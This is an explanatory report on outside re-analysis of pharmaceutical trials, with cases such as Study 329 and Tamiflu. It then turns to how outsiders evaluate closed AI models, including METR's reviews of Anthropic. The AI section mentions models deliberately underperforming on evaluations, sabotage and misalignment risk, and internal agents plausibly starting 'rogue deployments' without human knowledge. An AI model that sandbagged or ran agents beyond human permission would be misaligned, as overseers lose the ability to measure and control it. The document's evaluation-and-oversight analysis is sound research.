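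This knowledge is dangerous because a researcher can try several methods and report the one that gives the most striking answer. Suppose a treatment does nothing. A single test at the usual threshold still has a 5% chance of showing an effect, and five independent tests have a 23% chance of showing at least one. Analyses of the same patients overlap, so the risk from five attempts is lower than 23% but still above 5%. Researchers can do this without intending to mislead. Baldwin, Pingault and colleagues (2022), in *Protecting against researcher bias in secondary data analysis*, point out that people tend to see patterns in noise and favour results that match what they already believe.

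Some re-analysts also have a stake in the answer. A rival company, a litigant or a campaigner may gain from casting doubt on a trial even if the doubt doesn't last. The Scholarly Kitchen's *Virtual Reality Research* (2014) quotes an editorial in the medical journal JAMA warning that sharing data "will likely impede, not improve, scientific understanding" if the re-analysts are more likely to be biased than the original team.

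The condition in that sentence matters most. A company that sells the drug also has a financial interest, usually a larger one than that of a university team that wants to check it. Hollis and colleagues accept that some people who request data want to refute the original analysis, but would address this bias by judging the re-analysis on its merits. That seems right, as long as the re-analysts leave a record that others can judge.

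#### Fixing the plan before seeing the data

The usual remedy is to plan the analysis in advance, as trials already do. Hollis and colleagues want re-analysts to write down their question, the patients they will include, their statistical models and how they will handle missing data before they get access. They should also explain every departure from the original method and state what they already know about its likely effect. Once they have the data, they should first reproduce the trial's main result to check that they understand the files. If anonymisation makes an exact match impossible, they can ask the sponsor to run its own analysis on the anonymised data for comparison.

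They also recommend discussing any important discrepancy with the original authors before publishing. This can prevent false alarms like the miscounted patients in the esketamine trial, but it also gives a sponsor time to prepare a rebuttal or press for changes before anyone else has seen the criticism.

An analysis plan protects against bias only if its author hasn't already looked at the data. Baldwin and colleagues describe the worst case, in which a researcher runs several analyses, picks one and then registers it as if it came first. They suggest that whoever holds the data should keep a log of who had access and when. Restricted platforms are well placed to do this, because a team has to submit its proposal before it gets the data. If a dataset is openly downloadable, nobody can be sure whether a researcher wrote the plan before looking at the data.

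#### How closely YODA's users followed their plans

In *Assessment of Concordance Between Yale Open Data Access (YODA) Project Data Requests*, Vazquez, Ross and colleagues compared what researchers had proposed to do with Johnson & Johnson's data with what they later published. They found 48 requests with at least one publication by October 2021. The authors included two of YODA's founders and three Johnson & Johnson employees.

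| Part of the request | Publications that matched fully | Share of 48 |
|---|---|---|
| Main objective | 33 | 69% |
| Trials analysed | 28 | 58% |
| Primary outcomes | 31 | 65% |
| Secondary outcomes | 25 | 52% |
| Broad statistical approach | 39 | 81% |

No publication matched its request on every point. The most common difference was analysing fewer trials than requested, which happened in 17 cases. Researchers may have good reasons for this, for instance if a trial turns out not to have measured what they need. The 17 publications whose primary outcomes didn't fully match are more worrying, because changing the main outcome after seeing the data is one of the faults that re-analysts look for in sponsors. But some of the 17 may only have added an outcome, which the team counted as a partial match.

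The results also contain an error. Vazquez and colleagues report that only one of the 48 publications matched fully on both primary and secondary outcomes, but if 31 matched on primary outcomes and 25 on secondary outcomes, at least eight must have matched on both. The finding that none matched on everything could still be correct, but the separate counts are safer to rely on.

Most YODA users ask new questions, so these figures describe secondary analysts in general, not people checking a trial. They also don't show that outsiders are sloppier than the original investigators. Baldwin and colleagues cite the COMPare project, which examined 67 trials in five leading medical journals. On average, the articles reported 58% of the outcomes that the investigators had specified and added about five new ones without saying so. The two studies measured different things, so their rates aren't comparable,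 but both outsiders and original investigators depart from their plans. Outsiders can explain every departure in their papers, as Vazquez and colleagues recommend.

### How to read a conflict between two analyses

A reader should check that the two analyses address the same question before asking which is right. In *Marital status and risk of cardiovascular disease*, analysts given the same data and research question got widely different results. Much of the spread arose because some followed people over time while others compared them at a single point in time. Analyses that estimated the same quantity from samples of similar size agreed more closely. The anaemia trial may be similar, since the new haemoglobin threshold changed which treatment policy the analysis was about.

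If both analyses ask the same question, the next step is to list the choices on which they differ and find out when each side made them, which dated protocols and analysis plans can show. If the sponsor abandoned its plan and the re-analysts restored it, the re-analysis is more credible. If the sponsor kept to its plan and the re-analysts picked a new method after reading the results, their finding justifies further investigation but does not yet correct the original. Timing doesn't matter for a plain error, such as counting the same patient twice, because anyone with the data can confirm it.

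Aczel and colleagues point out that registering a method in advance stops researchers from choosing whichever one favors their theory, but doesn't make that method better than the alternatives. So readers also need to know whether the conclusion holds under each reasonable choice of method.

In the migraine trial, for example, the company followed its plan and left out the 100 people who dropped out on the drug and the 20 who dropped out on placebo, while the re-analysts counted them all as not having improved. There are also ways to handle dropouts that fall between these two.

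| Assumption about people who dropped out | Improved on drug | Improved on placebo | Difference, with 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 50% | 40% | 10 points ± 7.5 |
| 40% of them improved | 47.5% | 40% | 7.5 points ± 6.9 |
| 20% of them improved | 42.5% | 39% | 3.5 points ± 6.8 |
| None of them improved | 37.5% | 38% | −0.5 points ± 6.7 |

The first two assumptions give a statistically significant benefit and the last two don't. The middle two margins are slightly too narrow because they treat guesses about missing patients as observations. The company committed to its method too early to have chosen it to suit the results, but its conclusion depends on what happened to the people who stopped taking the drug. The re-analysts haven't shown that the drug is useless either. A fair summary would give the range of results and explain why they differ. If the trial's staff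 had followed up the people who dropped out, their records might settle the matter.

Baldwin and colleagues recommend a much larger version of this exercise, called a multiverse analysis, in which researchers run every defensible combination of choices and report all the results. This leaves less room for picking a preferred result, but the outcome still depends on which choices count as defensible. Adding many poor methods can obscure a sound result, and leaving out an inconvenient method can make a weak result look stronger. The two sides in a dispute will often disagree about which methods are reasonable too, so whoever decides should do so before knowing what result each method gives.

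## Cases in which trial claims were overturned or revised

In most of the best-known reversals, the published article left out something that other documents contained, such as the outcome named in the protocol, a harm that a doctor had recorded, or the second half of a trial's results. Few reversals depended on a fine point of statistics. Outsiders obtained the documents through data platforms, lawsuits, regulators and a campaigning journal.

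### Study 329: paroxetine in adolescents

In 2001 Martin Keller of Brown University and 21 co-authors reported on Study 329, a trial of the antidepressant paroxetine (Paxil) in 275 depressed adolescents aged 12 to 18. For eight weeks, participants took paroxetine, the older antidepressant imipramine, or a placebo. The sponsor, SmithKline Beecham, had recently become part of GSK. The article concluded, as The BMJ quotes it, that paroxetine was "generally well tolerated and effective for major depression in adolescents".

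Applied Clinical Trials reported that the FDA criticised the study in 2002, when American doctors wrote more than two million prescriptions for the drug for children and adolescents. *Sharing Individual Participant Data (IPD)* reports that New York's attorney general sued GSK for consumer fraud in 2004, alleging that the company had suppressed and misreported trial data. The settlement required GSK to publish its internal clinical study report.

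According to *Of Sophists and Spin-Doctors*, documents released in litigation also showed that a writer at a medical communications company produced every draft of the article, with limited input from the named authors. The authors deny that anyone ghostwrote it. In 2012 GSK agreed to pay $3 billion to settle civil and criminal charges, according to Retraction Watch's *Controversial Paxil “Study 329” earns expression of concern after critic sues publisher* (2025). The charges included unlawfully promoting paroxetine for adolescents and helping to prepare a misleading journal article.

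Critics therefore had good reason to distrust the article long before they saw the patient-level data. In June 2013, researchers from an initiative to correct misreported trials asked GSK whether it would correct the article. GSK replied that the article reflected its authors' "honestly-held views" and was not misleading. Le Noury, Nardo and colleagues re-analysed the trial in *Restoring Study 329* (2015). They sent GSK their analysis protocol on 28 October 2013, and the company approved it on 4 December.

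#### The result on benefit

The trial's protocol named two primary outcomes. One was the fall in each patient's score on the Hamilton scale, which measures depression from 0 to 52. The other was the share of patients who responded, meaning their score at least halved or ended at 8 or below. The planners had specified a difference of four points as large enough to matter to patients.

| Primary outcome | Paroxetine | Imipramine | Placebo | p-value across the three groups |
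|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in Hamilton score | 10.7 | 9.0 | 9.1 | 0.20 |
| Patients who responded | 66.7% | 58.5% | 55.2% | 0.27 |

Neither outcome came close to statistical significance. Yet Le Noury and colleagues found no discrepancy between their calculations and those in GSK's study report, so someone who only reproduced the company's figures would have confirmed them.

The two sides disagreed about which results to count. The study report included statistical comparisons on 28 measures, and the article listed eight. Only four measures gave significant results, and none of them appeared in the protocol or its amendments. Twenty-eight independent tests of a useless drug would have a 76% chance of at least one false positive. These measures overlap, but four successes out of 28 are still much weaker evidence than four out of eight.

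According to GSK's study report, the four extra measures came from an analysis plan that the company developed about two months before it learned which patients had taken which drug. Such a plan would partly answer the criticism, because the company could not have chosen the measures to fit the results. Le Noury's team repeatedly asked GSK for evidence of the plan and never got it.

The re-analysis called paroxetine "ineffective", which is slightly stronger than the data support. Paroxetine outperformed placebo by 1.6 points, and the published standard errors imply a margin of error of about 2.3 points either way. The trial therefore narrowly rules out the four-point benefit it was designed to detect, but not a smaller one. It gave no good evidence for the original article's claim that paroxetine was effective.

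#### The result on harm

| Patients with suicidal or self-injuring behaviour | Paroxetine (93 patients) | Imipramine (95) | Placebo (87) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 article | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| GSK's study report | 7 | 3 | 1 |
| 2015 re-analysis | 11 | 4 | 2 |

The imipramine and placebo figures in the last row each include one case that the re-analysts considered only possible.

Much of the increase came from how the company had labelled events. When a doctor reports a side effect, the sponsor's staff translate the doctor's words into a standard term so they can count similar events together. In SmithKline Beecham's dictionary, suicidal events came under "emotional lability". Le Noury's team recoded the doctors' original wording with the dictionary that regulators now use. The coders did not know which drug each patient had taken.

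The article made harms harder to see in other ways too. It listed only side effects that occurred in at least 5% of patients, so a problem could go unlisted if staff had recorded it under several labels. It also grouped psychiatric events with headaches and dizziness, which were common even on placebo. After separating out the psychiatric events, the re-analysts counted 103 on paroxetine and 24 on placebo.

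Some of these counts depend on judgement. Le Noury and colleagues included events that occurred while patients were coming off the drugs, which the company seems to have handled differently, and they name three patients whose behaviour another coder might classify differently. They ran no statistical tests on harms because they knew of no valid way to interpret the results. But even the company's study report recorded seven suicidal patients on paroxetine and one on placebo, and the original article gave a lower figure.

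#### Why the case report forms mattered

GSK initially gave the team the datasets through a remote system. After further negotiation, it added about 77,000 pages of completed case report forms. The team, which called the system "the periscope", could view only one page at a time and could not print or annotate anything. It took them about a thousand hours to read the forms of 93 patients, roughly a third of the trial's patients. These were the 85 listed in the study report as having left the trial and eight others known to have become suicidal. At least 1,000 pages were missing.

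The forms contained side effects that never reached the study report's listings.

| Side effects among the 93 patients | Paroxetine | Imipramine | Placebo |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the case report forms | 159 | 257 | 77 |
| In the study report's listings | 136 | 240 | 67 |
| Share missing from the listings | 14% | 7% | 13% |

The listings missed about the same share of events on paroxetine as on placebo, so the gaps look more like careless copying than an attempt to protect the drug. But just over half of the missing paroxetine events were psychiatric. The re-analysts also used the forms to revise the recorded reasons why patients had left. The company's report attributed none of the early withdrawals on paroxetine to suicidality, and the re-analysts attributed five to it.

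*Sharing Individual Participant Data (IPD)* credits the forms with letting the team reclassify harms. The forms helped, but the re-analysts' count of 11 suicidal patients came from the study report, whose appendix preserved the doctors' original words. The team most needed the uncoded description of each event. An analysis-ready dataset that recorded these events only as "emotional lability" would have hidden the problem, however carefully outsiders analysed it.

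The secure environment also made the re-analysis less reliable. The team couldn't print the forms and give copies to several independent coders, so one person read them and a second helped with unclear cases. Independent coding would have been especially valuable because two of the re-analysts had worked for GSK's opponents in court. According to the disclosures of Le Noury and colleagues, David Healy had been an expert witness for people suing over paroxetine, and a law firm had paid Jon Jureidini to analyse company documents in a class action over Study 329. The team's figures on the drug's benefit match the company's, so readers don't have to trust the team on that point. The new counts of harms depend more on the coders, which is partly why the team posted its data and coding for others to check.

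#### What happened to the article

The re-analysis came too late to change much about how doctors used paroxetine. Psychiatric News' *Will Paroxetine Controversy Change Clinical Practice?* pointed out that the FDA had first warned about the drug's use in young people more than a decade earlier. Sasich (2015), in *Paroxetine and Study 329*, noted that anyone could have learned from the FDA's website in 1998 that the drug had not been shown to be safe and effective in children.

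Critics had asked for a retraction for years. Brown University, Keller's employer, declined to support one (The Brown Daily Herald, 2013). The journal that had published the article issued its first warning, an expression of concern, on 30 September 2025, ten years after the re-analysis. It wrote in the notice that a review was under way, without explaining what the concerns were. By then, other papers had cited the article 451 times, some approvingly, according to Retraction Watch.

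The notice followed a lawsuit by George Murgatroyd, an attorney who had represented families whose children died by suicide after taking paroxetine. He sued the journal's owner and its publisher, Elsevier, under a consumer protection law, arguing that they were selling a fraudulent article. Murgatroyd and Jureidini believe the suit prompted the notice, but the journal has not said so.

A judge of the Superior Court of the District of Columbia dismissed *Murgatroyd v. American Academy of Child and Adolescent Psychiatry* on 24 March 2026 without deciding whether the article was accurate. The judge found that Murgatroyd had no standing to sue because he had bought the article for a book he was writing, not to test it for consumers, and that a journal article is not a consumer good. Murgatroyd could still refile, and the journal had not finished its review, according to Retraction Watch's *Judge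 tosses lawsuit over controversial Paxil ‘Study 329’*.

### Medtronic's bone graft protein

Surgeons who fuse two vertebrae traditionally bridge the gap with bone from the patient's hip, which can hurt for a long time afterwards. Medtronic's protein rhBMP-2, sold as Infuse, makes new bone grow without a graft. The early articles on Medtronic's trials presented it as remarkably safe and at least as good as a hip graft. In a 2011 review in *The Spine Journal*, Eugene Carragee and colleagues compared 13 of these industry-sponsored articles with FDA documents and other studies. The articles covered 780 patients who had received the protein and attributed no adverse events to it, but Carragee's team concluded that complications were common.

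Medtronic was under pressure from this review and from a US Senate inquiry into its payments to surgeons. It gave Yale the trial data for what became the YODA Project's first assignment. Yale commissioned two teams, one at the University of York in England and one at Oregon Health & Science University, and they did not coordinate their analyses. Both teams published in *Annals of Internal Medicine* in 2013.

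| Finding, compared with a hip graft unless stated | York | Oregon |
|---|---|---|
| Fusion of the bones at two years | 12% higher with the protein | Similar |
| Pain and disability at two years | Better by 3.5 points on a 100-point scale, too little for patients to notice | Similar |
| Other harms | More pain at or soon after surgery | More wound complications and trouble swallowing after neck surgery |
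| Risk of cancer, relative to patients who did not get the protein | 1.98 times (95% interval 0.86 to 4.54) | 3.45 times (1.98 to 6.00) |

The teams differed most over cancer. Oregon's estimate was statistically significant and York's wasn't, so someone who read only one of the papers might have been alarmed or fairly reassured, depending on which one it was. Both estimates were based on a small number of cancers, and both teams treated them with caution. The teams agreed that the protein does not make patients noticeably better off than a graft does.

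Study 329 had no second team of re-analysts, so nobody can tell how far another count of its suicidal patients would have differed.

The Oregon team also compared the data with Medtronic's earlier articles. It concluded that the articles had misrepresented both benefits and harms by reporting results selectively, publishing some results more than once and leaving out complications. Medtronic maintained that the product was safe and effective for its approved uses. The patient-level data supported part of the original claim, since the protein fused bones at least as well as a graft, but did not support the claim of exceptional safety.

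### TORCH

GSK's TORCH trial tested an inhaler combining the drugs salmeterol and fluticasone in about 6,100 people with chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. The main article, published in 2007, reported that the reduction in deaths narrowly missed statistical significance, but that the inhaler cut flare-ups by a quarter.

In 2018 outside researchers who had obtained the patient-level data reported that miscounted outcomes had inflated one of the trial's effects. According to Siebert and colleagues, the re-analysis suggests that the original study overestimated the benefit. This correction to the size of an effect is much milder than the result in Study 329, but it can still matter to a doctor weighing a modest benefit against side effects.

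Outsiders can find errors such as double counting in an ordinary shared dataset if it records each event separately with its date. For example, if a patient sees two doctors about the same flare-up, the dates may show that the trial counted it twice. Outsiders couldn't see the mistake in a dataset that gives only a total for each patient.

### Oseltamivir

Governments spent heavily on stockpiles of Roche's influenza drug oseltamivir (Tamiflu), partly because they expected it to prevent complications and hospital admissions. Much of the evidence came from a 2003 article that pooled ten of Roche's trials, only two of which had appeared in journals. Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, had relied on the article. In 2009 a Japanese paediatrician, Keiji Hayashi, asked how Cochrane's reviewers could vouch for the other eight trials, which they had never seen.

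The Cochrane reviewers could not verify the published claims about Tamiflu, so they asked Roche for the trial data. Over the next four years, Roche offered extracts and set conditions for access, while The BMJ published the correspondence and campaigned for full release. The European Medicines Agency provided parts of some clinical study reports in 2011, and Roche supplied complete ones in 2013. The reviewers chose to work from these reports instead of journal articles.

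A 2014 review of 20 oseltamivir trials found that the drug shortened adults' symptoms by about 17 hours, from 7 days to 6.3. It also caused nausea and vomiting, and the reviewers found no reliable evidence that it reduced hospital admissions. They couldn't confirm that it prevented pneumonia, because most of the trials had not used a strict definition of the illness.

Roche rejected these conclusions. In 2015 another group, funded by a grant from Roche, published an analysis in *The Lancet* of patient-level data from nine trials. Among patients with confirmed influenza, 0.6% of those on oseltamivir were hospitalized, compared with 1.7% of those on placebo.

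The Cochrane review and the 2015 analysis studied different populations. The Cochrane review counted everyone in the trials, including people without influenza, as a doctor without a test would have to when deciding whom to treat. The 2015 analysis focused on patients who had influenza. The Cochrane reviewers also argued that the drug could interfere with the antibody tests used to confirm infection, which would make "infected" patients in the treatment and placebo groups hard to compare. Full access to the trial data showed how uncertain the original claim was, but it did not produce an answer that both sides accepted.

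### Celecoxib and what regulators find

The article mentioned earlier that reported six-month results, although the protocol had specified a longer period, covered Pharmacia's trial of the painkiller celecoxib and appeared in JAMA in 2000. The FDA already had the full results, and outsiders learned of them when its advisers met in public in February 2001. One of those advisers, Michael Wolfe, had written a favourable editorial to accompany the article without knowing that later results existed.

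The researchers defended the shorter period, arguing that too many patients had left the trial by six months for later comparisons to be fair. This was a reasonable concern, as the migraine example shows. But readers could not judge the argument in 2000, because the article did not mention that the longer results existed.

Regulators still find problems that journals miss. *Experts recommend increased visibility for regulatory analysis of primary clinical trial data* (Craven, 2025) describes how Chinese cancer researchers compared the journal articles on three trials with the FDA's reviews. All three trials had met their main goals.

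| Drug | What the FDA's review brought out |
|---|---|
| Olaparib, for prostate cancer | Patients without a mutation in a BRCA gene might do worse. The FDA approved the drug only for those with one. |
| Sotorasib, for lung cancer | Investigators, who knew which drug each patient was taking, read scans in a way that favoured sotorasib. Re-readings that the company had requested changed the interim results. |
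| Ciltacabtagene autoleucel, a cell therapy for blood cancer | More patients died from side effects in the first 90 days, and overall survival was declining in the first ten months. |

An outsider with an analysis-ready dataset might have found the pattern in the olaparib trial. The problem with sotorasib would have been much harder to spot, because it involved how people read the scans and when the company asked them for new readings. A regulator can demand records of this, but a platform user usually gets only the final readings.

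The FDA re-analyses trials routinely, so it also doesn't have to wait for someone to become suspicious. But few doctors see what it finds. Aaron Kesselheim of Harvard told Craven that few people know how to get the minutes of the agency's advisory meetings, and that it held such meetings for only 5% to 10% of new drug approvals. Joseph Ross, of the YODA Project, suggested that the National Library of Medicine index the agency's reviews so that they come up when a doctor searches for a drug. He doubted that the agency should publish the reviews as journal articles, because companies had supplied the data to get a drug approved and did not expect the agency to publish it.

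Using these documents can take a lot of work, as a recent dispute shows. In November 2026, Kennedy wrote in *The FDA considered the key Auvelity trial negative* that the FDA had judged an important trial of the antidepressant Auvelity to be negative, although the *American Journal of Psychiatry* had published it as clearly positive. Kennedy, a doctor, says he spent more than 200 hours on FDA documents, trial records and legal filings, and the journal has published his letter about the trial. This is one critic's reading, and the FDA did approve the drug. But if he is right, attentive readers could still miss a conflict between a journal article and the FDA's documents, as readers of the celecoxib article did in 2000.

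### A trial with its groups swapped

The retracted trial of a self-management programme for chronic lung disease is unusual because nobody outside the team suspected a problem. Researchers at Johns Hopkins University had randomly assigned 240 hospital patients to the programme or to usual care. Their 2018 article in JAMA reported an average of 0.72 further hospital stays and emergency visits per patient over six months with the programme and 1.40 without it, but the two figures were reversed.

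The mistake occurred during data preparation, when the team converted the codes for the two patient groups from 1 and 2 to 0 and 1. The conversion swapped the groups, so every later calculation was correct but its results were labelled with the wrong group. After the retraction, the journal published a corrected version.

Burgwinkel and colleagues suggest that someone might have caught the error earlier if the journal had required the team to share its data and code. An outsider could have found the error only if the team had shared the original assignment list or the few lines of code that converted it.

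### What it took to find each problem

| Case | What first raised doubts | What settled or sharpened the question | Would an analysis-ready dataset alone have been enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 329 | FDA criticism and lawsuits | The protocol, the study report and doctors' descriptions of side effects | No |
| Bone graft protein | Surgeons' comparison of articles with FDA documents | Patient-level data from all the sponsor's trials | Mostly |
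| TORCH | Not recorded in later accounts | Patient-level data | Probably, if it dated each event |
| Oseltamivir | A doctor's question about unpublished trials | Full clinical study reports | Only if it covered the unpublished trials |
| Celecoxib | The FDA's review | Results for the full period | Yes, together with the protocol |
| Lung disease programme | The authors' own further analysis | The code that prepared the data | No |

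Dated documents were as useful as patient-level data in exposing these problems. The trial protocols were enough to show that Study 329's significant outcomes were added late and that the celecoxib article reported only the first six months of data. For oseltamivir, reviewers learned a great deal from study reports alone. These documents pose much less risk to patients' privacy than individual records do, so sponsors have a weaker case for withholding them. Patient-level data was more useful for questions about harm, but only when the records kept enough detail.

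Data platforms seldom started these corrections. Outsiders suspected Study 329 because of a regulator and a series of lawsuits, and its study report became public through a court settlement rather than a data request. Medtronic opened its records after surgeons and senators had embarrassed it. Roche resisted reviewers' requests for years, even though a medical journal supported them. Access was valuable because it let outsiders check their suspicions against the data, but someone else had usually identified what to examine. A system that relied on voluntary requests alone would probably have missed or delayed several of these corrections.

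Litigation is a slow and expensive way to check science, and it produces documents only where somebody has a legal claim. The parties also pay experts to take sides, which gave GSK's defenders a reason to question the re-analysts. In Murgatroyd's suit, the court did not even need to consider whether the article was true. But no platform could have forced GSK to reveal who drafted the article.

These cases cannot be used to estimate how often trials mislead. They are well known because something went wrong, and there is no matching list of suspected trials that turned out to be sound. The platforms' own record has a similar problem. Of the three early re-analyses based on platform data, the one of Study 329 contradicted the original, the one of TORCH reduced an effect, and the one of SMART-AF broadly agreed. But critics already knew that Study 329 was misreported when they chose it. Even if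 the three trials had been drawn at random, two out of three would be compatible with a true error rate anywhere from about 9% to 99%.

These cases are also compatible with the near-perfect agreement found in reanalyses of trials that researchers chose in advance. Those reanalyses mostly rechecked main outcomes using cleaned data. This method would have caught the switched outcomes in Study 329, but not its relabelled suicidal behaviour or the swapped groups in the lung disease trial. Nobody has checked the case report forms of a random sample of trials, so the share of harms lost between the clinic and the journal article is unknown.

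## Outside checks of closed AI models so far

Unlike researchers who re-analyse a drug trial, outsiders who check a closed AI model seldom get the records behind the company's claims. They usually test the model with their own questions, so most of their work is closer to replication than to re-analysis. This costs far less than recruiting new patients, and outsiders can finish a test within days, but they learn little from the scores about how the developer reached its own conclusions. Since 2025 a few groups have also examined internal documents, unreleased models or a company's research data, each time with the developer's permission.

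### What each kind of access can test

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes access by how much of the model outsiders can reach, how much they learn about it and how long they have.

| Form of access | What outsiders get | What they can test |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface | Answers from the released model, with its safeguards on | How the product behaves for ordinary users |
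| Special interface | Answers from an unreleased model or a version without safeguards, sometimes with its written reasoning | Whether the model has a dangerous ability |
| Deeper interface | Some or all of the model's internal workings | Whether questions alone have missed an ability or a hidden goal |
| Internal documents and staff | Test results, training details, interviews | Whether the developer's evidence supports its public claims |
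| Protected environment | Answers to approved questions, but not the underlying data or weights | Whatever the approved code can measure |

A released model's safeguards can hide what it could do without them, and usage limits may leave an evaluator with too few answers for reliable statistics. Testing after release also comes too late to influence the decision to release. For these reasons, developers let some evaluators test a model before release, sometimes in a version that doesn't refuse harmful requests. Evaluators who can also read the model's reasoning have a better chance of telling whether it is unable to do a task or is deliberately underperforming.

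A deeper interface might show the probability the model gave to each possible next word, or the numbers it computes internally. With full access, evaluators can also train the model further to see what abilities emerge. Developers have some reason to be wary of giving deeper access. Charnock and colleagues point out that outsiders can use next-word probabilities to work out a model's size and parts of its design.

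Attackers also target evaluators. METR, a California nonprofit that tests leading AI models, disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

Evaluators often have little time. Apollo Research, a British safety group, and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, each had less than a week to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to Charnock and colleagues. The longest assessments they describe last more than 20 working days, which leaves time to design new tests and fix faulty ones.

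Developers control nearly all outside checks of closed AI models. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) report in *Frontier AI Auditing* that companies usually grant non-public access through individual contracts whose terms outsiders rarely see. A developer can influence when an assessment takes place, what it covers and what the evaluators publish.

### Getting answers without seeing the data

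OpenMined, a nonprofit, has built software that lets researchers study a company's data or model without seeing either. A researcher sends a question and the code to answer it. The company reviews both and, if it agrees, runs the code and returns only the result. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) describes two pilots.

In 2023 the French video site Dailymotion loaded records of its recommendations onto a secure server. The records linked each video's title and tags to how strongly its algorithm had recommended the video. Outside researchers wrote their code on mock data, then proposed to test whether the algorithm disproportionately promoted sexually suggestive videos. Dailymotion approved the question, and the researchers found no disproportionate promotion of highly suggestive videos. Because the researchers never saw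 the real records, they and Dailymotion avoided the long legal review that often delays such work.

The result depends on Dailymotion having supplied complete records, which the software couldn't verify. Beers and Toner propose checks that might one day stop an owner from deleting logs or swapping in a different model.

OpenMined ran the other pilot with AISI and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Unlike trial platforms, it had to protect the outsiders' secrets too. A developer that sees an evaluator's questions could train its next model on them, and questions about biological weapons may be dangerous in themselves. OpenMined therefore put the model and the questions in a secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer that neither side could look into. The enclave issued certificates proving that it had run only code that both sides had approved. After setup, the test took less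 than two hours.

The pilot was a rehearsal using public biology questions and GPT-2, a model that OpenAI released in 2019 and anyone can download. It showed that a company and a government body could share control of a test, but it didn't check any claim about Claude.

In every deployment that Beers and Toner describe, the owner could approve or refuse each research question. They want laws that could compel companies to allow important research, and they conclude that companies can no longer treat privacy, security and intellectual property as conclusive reasons to refuse access. The pilots support that conclusion for questions about stored records, as at Dailymotion, but not yet for the largest models, since Beers and Toner acknowledge that scaling up the enclave will take significant engineering. Charnock and colleagues, writing later, still considered such tools too slow and cumbersome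 for reliable use at scale.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic publishes reports arguing that its models pose little risk of catastrophe, and METR has reviewed several of them. These reviews are closer to reading a sponsor's clinical study report than to testing the product. For a 2025 report on the risk of sabotage by its models, Anthropic gave METR non-public evidence in writing and in conversation. METR judged that Anthropic's redactions to the public version were, on balance, justified (METR, 2025). In March 2026, METR read the unredacted report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and found most of its evidence clearly presented (METR, 2026).

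A review two months later was much more critical. Anthropic had argued in a February report that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research, based partly on a survey of staff who used the models. METR (2026) found that the survey proved little because it had too few respondents and its questions were too coarse. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on the report's evidence alone, but accepted it because of later evidence, including METR's own tests of the model.

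Anthropic had also relied on internal tests and monitoring that readers couldn't see. In an updated version of the review, METR said it had not assessed whether the company was right to leave this material out.

#### The terms of access

METR's terms of access have varied between projects. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR examined AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It concluded that the agents could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments" (groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission) but could not have made them hard to shut down. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had much narrower access for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*.

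| Work by METR | What it examined | What the companies could do before publication |
|---|---|---|
| Assessment of four developers, early 2026 | Their most capable internal models, the models' written reasoning and non-public information | Redact their own information or withdraw silently, but not veto the report |
| Review of Anthropic's misalignment claims, October 2026 | Anthropic's internal risk report | Veto or redact the review, though Anthropic did neither |
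| Assessment of AI research at Anthropic, November 2026 | Internal data and about 15 staff interviews | Redact non-public information, though METR could disclose that it had done so |

Because companies could withdraw silently, readers can't know whether a fifth company joined the early assessment and then left. METR also acknowledged that it depended on the companies' goodwill. To protect those relationships, it contested relatively few redactions. It also sometimes left out an unflattering claim that it couldn't firmly defend and that had little bearing on its main findings.

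In October 2026 Anthropic widened METR's access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes the access as "employee-like". The reason it gives is that some information about the company's models is too dangerous or commercially sensitive to publish, so outsiders should examine it and report their conclusions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that six METR employees were working in Anthropic's offices on company equipment.

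Anthropic's policy is that evaluators should hold no equity in the company. METR took no payment for its November assessment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models, mostly to analyse data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The need for Anthropic's permission to do the same work again is therefore a greater threat to METR's independence than money.

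### How fast AI is speeding up research at Anthropic

A developer whose models help build their successors might improve them faster and faster, leaving outsiders less time to assess each one. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR studied whether this was happening at Anthropic. The company supplied test scores for unreleased models, figures on training and computing power, staff numbers and employee surveys, but it could decline individual requests. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR didn't try out the unreleased models itself and hadn't asked to.

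Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main published evidence is an index that combines scores from many tests.

| Basis of the estimate | Current rate of progress, relative to the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| METR's main analysis of the index | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
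| Other ways of analysing the same scores | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

The 95% interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The analyst's choices matter as much, especially the assumption about how the difficulty of the test questions varies. METR found that most of the alternatives fitted the scores about equally well, so the scores can't be used to tell which is right. METR published the whole range of estimates, as a multiverse analysis does for a disputed trial, and at the low end of that range progress has barely accelerated.

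METR was confident that faster growth in computing power didn't explain the change. It guessed, with a lot of uncertainty, that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of it. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so it may not apply to messier work. In informal polls, Anthropic's employees estimated their own speed-up at about 12 times on average, but METR treated this figure as very loose evidence.

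#### What the August report left out

In its public risk report in August, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read a private version, which was less definite. The private version gave a central estimate of just under two, which Anthropic thought was more likely to be too high than too low, though it said the true figure might plausibly exceed two. Using numbers from the private report, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97.

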